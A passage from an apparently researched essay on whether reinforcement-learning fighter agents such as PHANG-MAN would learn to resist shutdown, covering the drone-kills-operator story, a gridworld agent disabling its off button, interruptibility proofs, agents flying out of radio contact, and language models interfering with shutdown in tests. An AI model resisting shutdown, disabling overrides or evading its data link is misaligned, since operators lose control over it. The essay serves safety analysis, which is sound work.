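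*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of points can express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the designer has to rank the stop command above every other objective. The War Zone made a similar point less formally, asking why the drone only lost points for attacking friendly forces when its makers could have blocked such attacks entirely.

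The calculation also assumes that the drone could fire without a "yes". If every shot needed the operator's approval, a drone that killed the operator would lose the 240 points it could expect from 24 approved sites. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed a final decision from a human, yet killing the operator would help it only if it could fire without an answer. This inconsistency is another reason to doubt that anyone ran the simulation. It also suggests a simple remedy: separate software that locks the weapons until an approval arrives.

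An agent that learns by trial and error also has to discover that destroying the operator or the tower stops the refusals. It could only learn this if the simulator's programmers had included both as things weapons could destroy and made the refusals stop when either was gone. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) gives an example on a small grid, where people interrupt an agent with a button during training. The agent learns to leave its most rewarding square, walk to the button, disable it and come back. Even with the detour, its total reward of 9,945 is only slightly below the maximum. If the button is farther away, the agent takes much longer to discover that disabling it increases its reward.

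Hamilton was therefore right that the outcome is plausible, provided that the simulator offers the opportunity. Most air combat simulators probably don't.

### The same conditions applied to PHANG-MAN

Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN is the best agent to check, because its developers published its reward, inputs and training.

| Condition | Drone in the story | PHANG-MAN |
|---|---|---|
| A stop costs the agent reward | Yes, on every refused target | Yes, when it is in a firing position |
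| The agent observes whoever stops it | Apparently | No |
| The agent can affect whoever stops it | Yes, with its weapons | Not in the simulation |
| Training includes stops | Yes | None described |

Pope and colleagues list about 40 quantities that the simulator provided, nearly all of them about the two aircraft. None describes an operator or a radio link, or indicates whether the agent's commands are reaching the aircraft.

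PHANG-MAN controlled only the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, and in the simulator these could affect only the two aircraft. In a real two-seat jet, they would also affect the safety pilot, who may struggle to reach a switch during a hard turn. An agent could in principle benefit from that, but PHANG-MAN could not have learned to exploit it because it never trained with a pilot aboard.

The team trained PHANG-MAN against 30 opponents and against itself, but the paper describes no fight in which a person or separate software took control. It therefore meets only the first condition, and had no reason to resist interruption.

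PHANG-MAN also discounted distant rewards heavily. At its selector's discount rate, a reward one minute away counted for about 0.2 percent as much as an immediate one. Even if the selector could have predicted that a person would stop it in a minute, preparing for this would have added almost nothing to its discounted reward.

This conclusion is less certain for the agents that flew real jets, because their developers have not published full inputs or training methods. ACE's agents had controls similar to PHANG-MAN's and received the state of the aircraft, which suggests the same conclusion applies to them. Helsing's Centaur is harder to judge because its inputs include command-and-control tasks, so it receives at least some human instructions.

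### What an agent learns from interrupted episodes

Interruptions during training can change an agent's behaviour even if it has no off button to disable. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the outdoor work more.

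They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the learning method values the next step. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, they move their estimate towards

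Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning updates its estimate using the value of the best action available in the new state, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action a′ that actually followed. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but a person takes over and does something worth 2. With γ at 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning moves its estimate towards 9, while Sarsa moves towards 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid situations in which people step in.

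Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The changed version updates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

The proofs for these two methods assume a finite number of states and an agent that can get from any state to any other. A fighter satisfies neither assumption; for example, it cannot return to flight after a crash. The agent must also keep exploring, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start, although their probability may approach 1 over time. The paper leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe in this sense.

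Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other ways of overriding an agent. They found that methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, do give the agent an incentive to avoid overrides. They also found that whether a method creates this incentive doesn't depend on whether it learns from its own current behaviour (on-policy) or can learn from other behaviour (off-policy), contrary to a common explanation. One on-policy version of Sarsa ends up ignoring overrides just as Q-learning does.

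These results suggest that the choice of algorithm matters when developers train agents with interruptions. PHANG-MAN's method, soft actor-critic, estimates the value of the next state using actions drawn from the agent's own policy, much like the corrected Sarsa. But Lockheed Martin's team also counted the actual rewards over up to half a second of flight, so an override in that time would have affected the estimate. Heron's method, proximal policy optimization, evaluates actions largely by the rewards that followed them, so an override would probably lower its estimate of whatever the agent did just before.

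An agent that learns to act as though nobody will stop it isn't ideal either. If it closes too fast, it will keep doing so even when a safety pilot repeatedly stops it for that reason. It is better for engineers to put the pilot's objection into the reward or a constraint, as Shield AI did, than to hope the agent learns the right lesson from being switched off.

### Why a fixed policy does not learn from a disengagement

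An agent learns when a training program uses rewards to adjust the weights, the numbers inside its neural network. If that program isn't running in flight, the weights don't change. Even after the safety pilot has disengaged the agent ten times, it will respond to an identical situation as it did the first time, apart from any randomness built into the policy. Orseau and Armstrong treat a policy that has finished training as the easy case, and say that the real issue arises when an agent is constantly learning.

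An agent with fixed weights keeps the habits it learned in training, so one that had learned to avoid interruption would still avoid it in flight. The argument from fixed weights works for PHANG-MAN because its published training gave it no such habit.

Another complication is that some policies are recurrent, meaning they carry a summary of past observations from one step to the next. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that used a recurrent policy to avoid other aircraft. During an override, the policy kept updating its memory while something else flew the drone. When the policy regained control, the altered memory led to different actions, which changed the flight path and then the memory again. The risk of collision rose.

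The drone did not resist the override, but it flew worse afterwards. The best of three redesigned networks, which received information about the interruption, had 74 percent fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard recurrent network. The simulated drone flew at constant speed in a flat plane, so the figure is weak evidence about a fighter. But the problem could affect any recurrent agent that flies with software like Guardrails, which repeatedly takes control and hands it back.

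PHANG-MAN's flying policies had almost no memory. Their inputs included how much some quantities had changed over the previous ten steps, or a fifth of a second. Almost immediately after an override ended, it would have affected those inputs only through the aircraft's new position and motion.

### What would change the answer

An agent that plans a whole mission stands to lose more reward from being stopped than a dogfighting agent does, because in the formula above, the gain from removing the operator grows with the number of targets left. To have a reason to resist, the agent would also need to value rewards minutes or hours away, which a mission planner has to do anyway.

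The second change is to let the agent observe its data link. This could help it fly where it will stay in contact, but it could also learn to fly where it loses contact, without attacking anything. Suppose a completed mission earns 100 points, a cancelled one earns none, and operators cancel one mission in five. An agent that stays in contact earns 80 points on average. If the agent carries on alone after losing the link, it can earn 100 by flying behind a mountain. It earns more by staying in contact if losing the link instead sends it home with no points.

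The rule for a lost link therefore matters as much as the reward. Air forces want uncrewed aircraft to keep fighting through jamming, but under that rule an agent earns more reward by losing contact. Developers could avoid this by training the agent without recalls, or by ensuring that it earns no more reward when the link fails.

Retraining on real flights is the most immediate concern, since ACE's teams already changed their agents between flights. Engineers have to decide how to record a fight that a pilot cut short. If they record it as ending with no further reward, the effect depends on who was winning. PHANG-MAN's Conservative Shooter, for example, gained reward in a firing position and lost about as much under fire, so a stop would deprive it of reward when it was winning and prevent further losses when it was losing. Retraining it on this data might teach it to provoke a safety trip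 whenever it was losing.

Leaving out the interrupted fights creates a different problem, because it can make reckless attacks look safer than they are. If an agent makes 100 reckless attacks, pilots stop 30 and the other 70 succeed, every reckless attack left in the data will be a success. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. Automatic protection has a similar effect. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with such protection always risks making the agent dependent on it.

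Agents built on language models could meet several of these conditions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Unlike PHANG-MAN, those models had access to tools and a shutdown mechanism. The finding is relevant to Saab's plan to combine language models with reinforcement learning, though Saab has not said what such a model could observe or control.

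*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. The X-62A's safety switch already works this way. On an uncrewed aircraft, engineers would also have to keep the agent from influencing the radio link through its choice of route. This is much harder because flying the aircraft is the agent's job.
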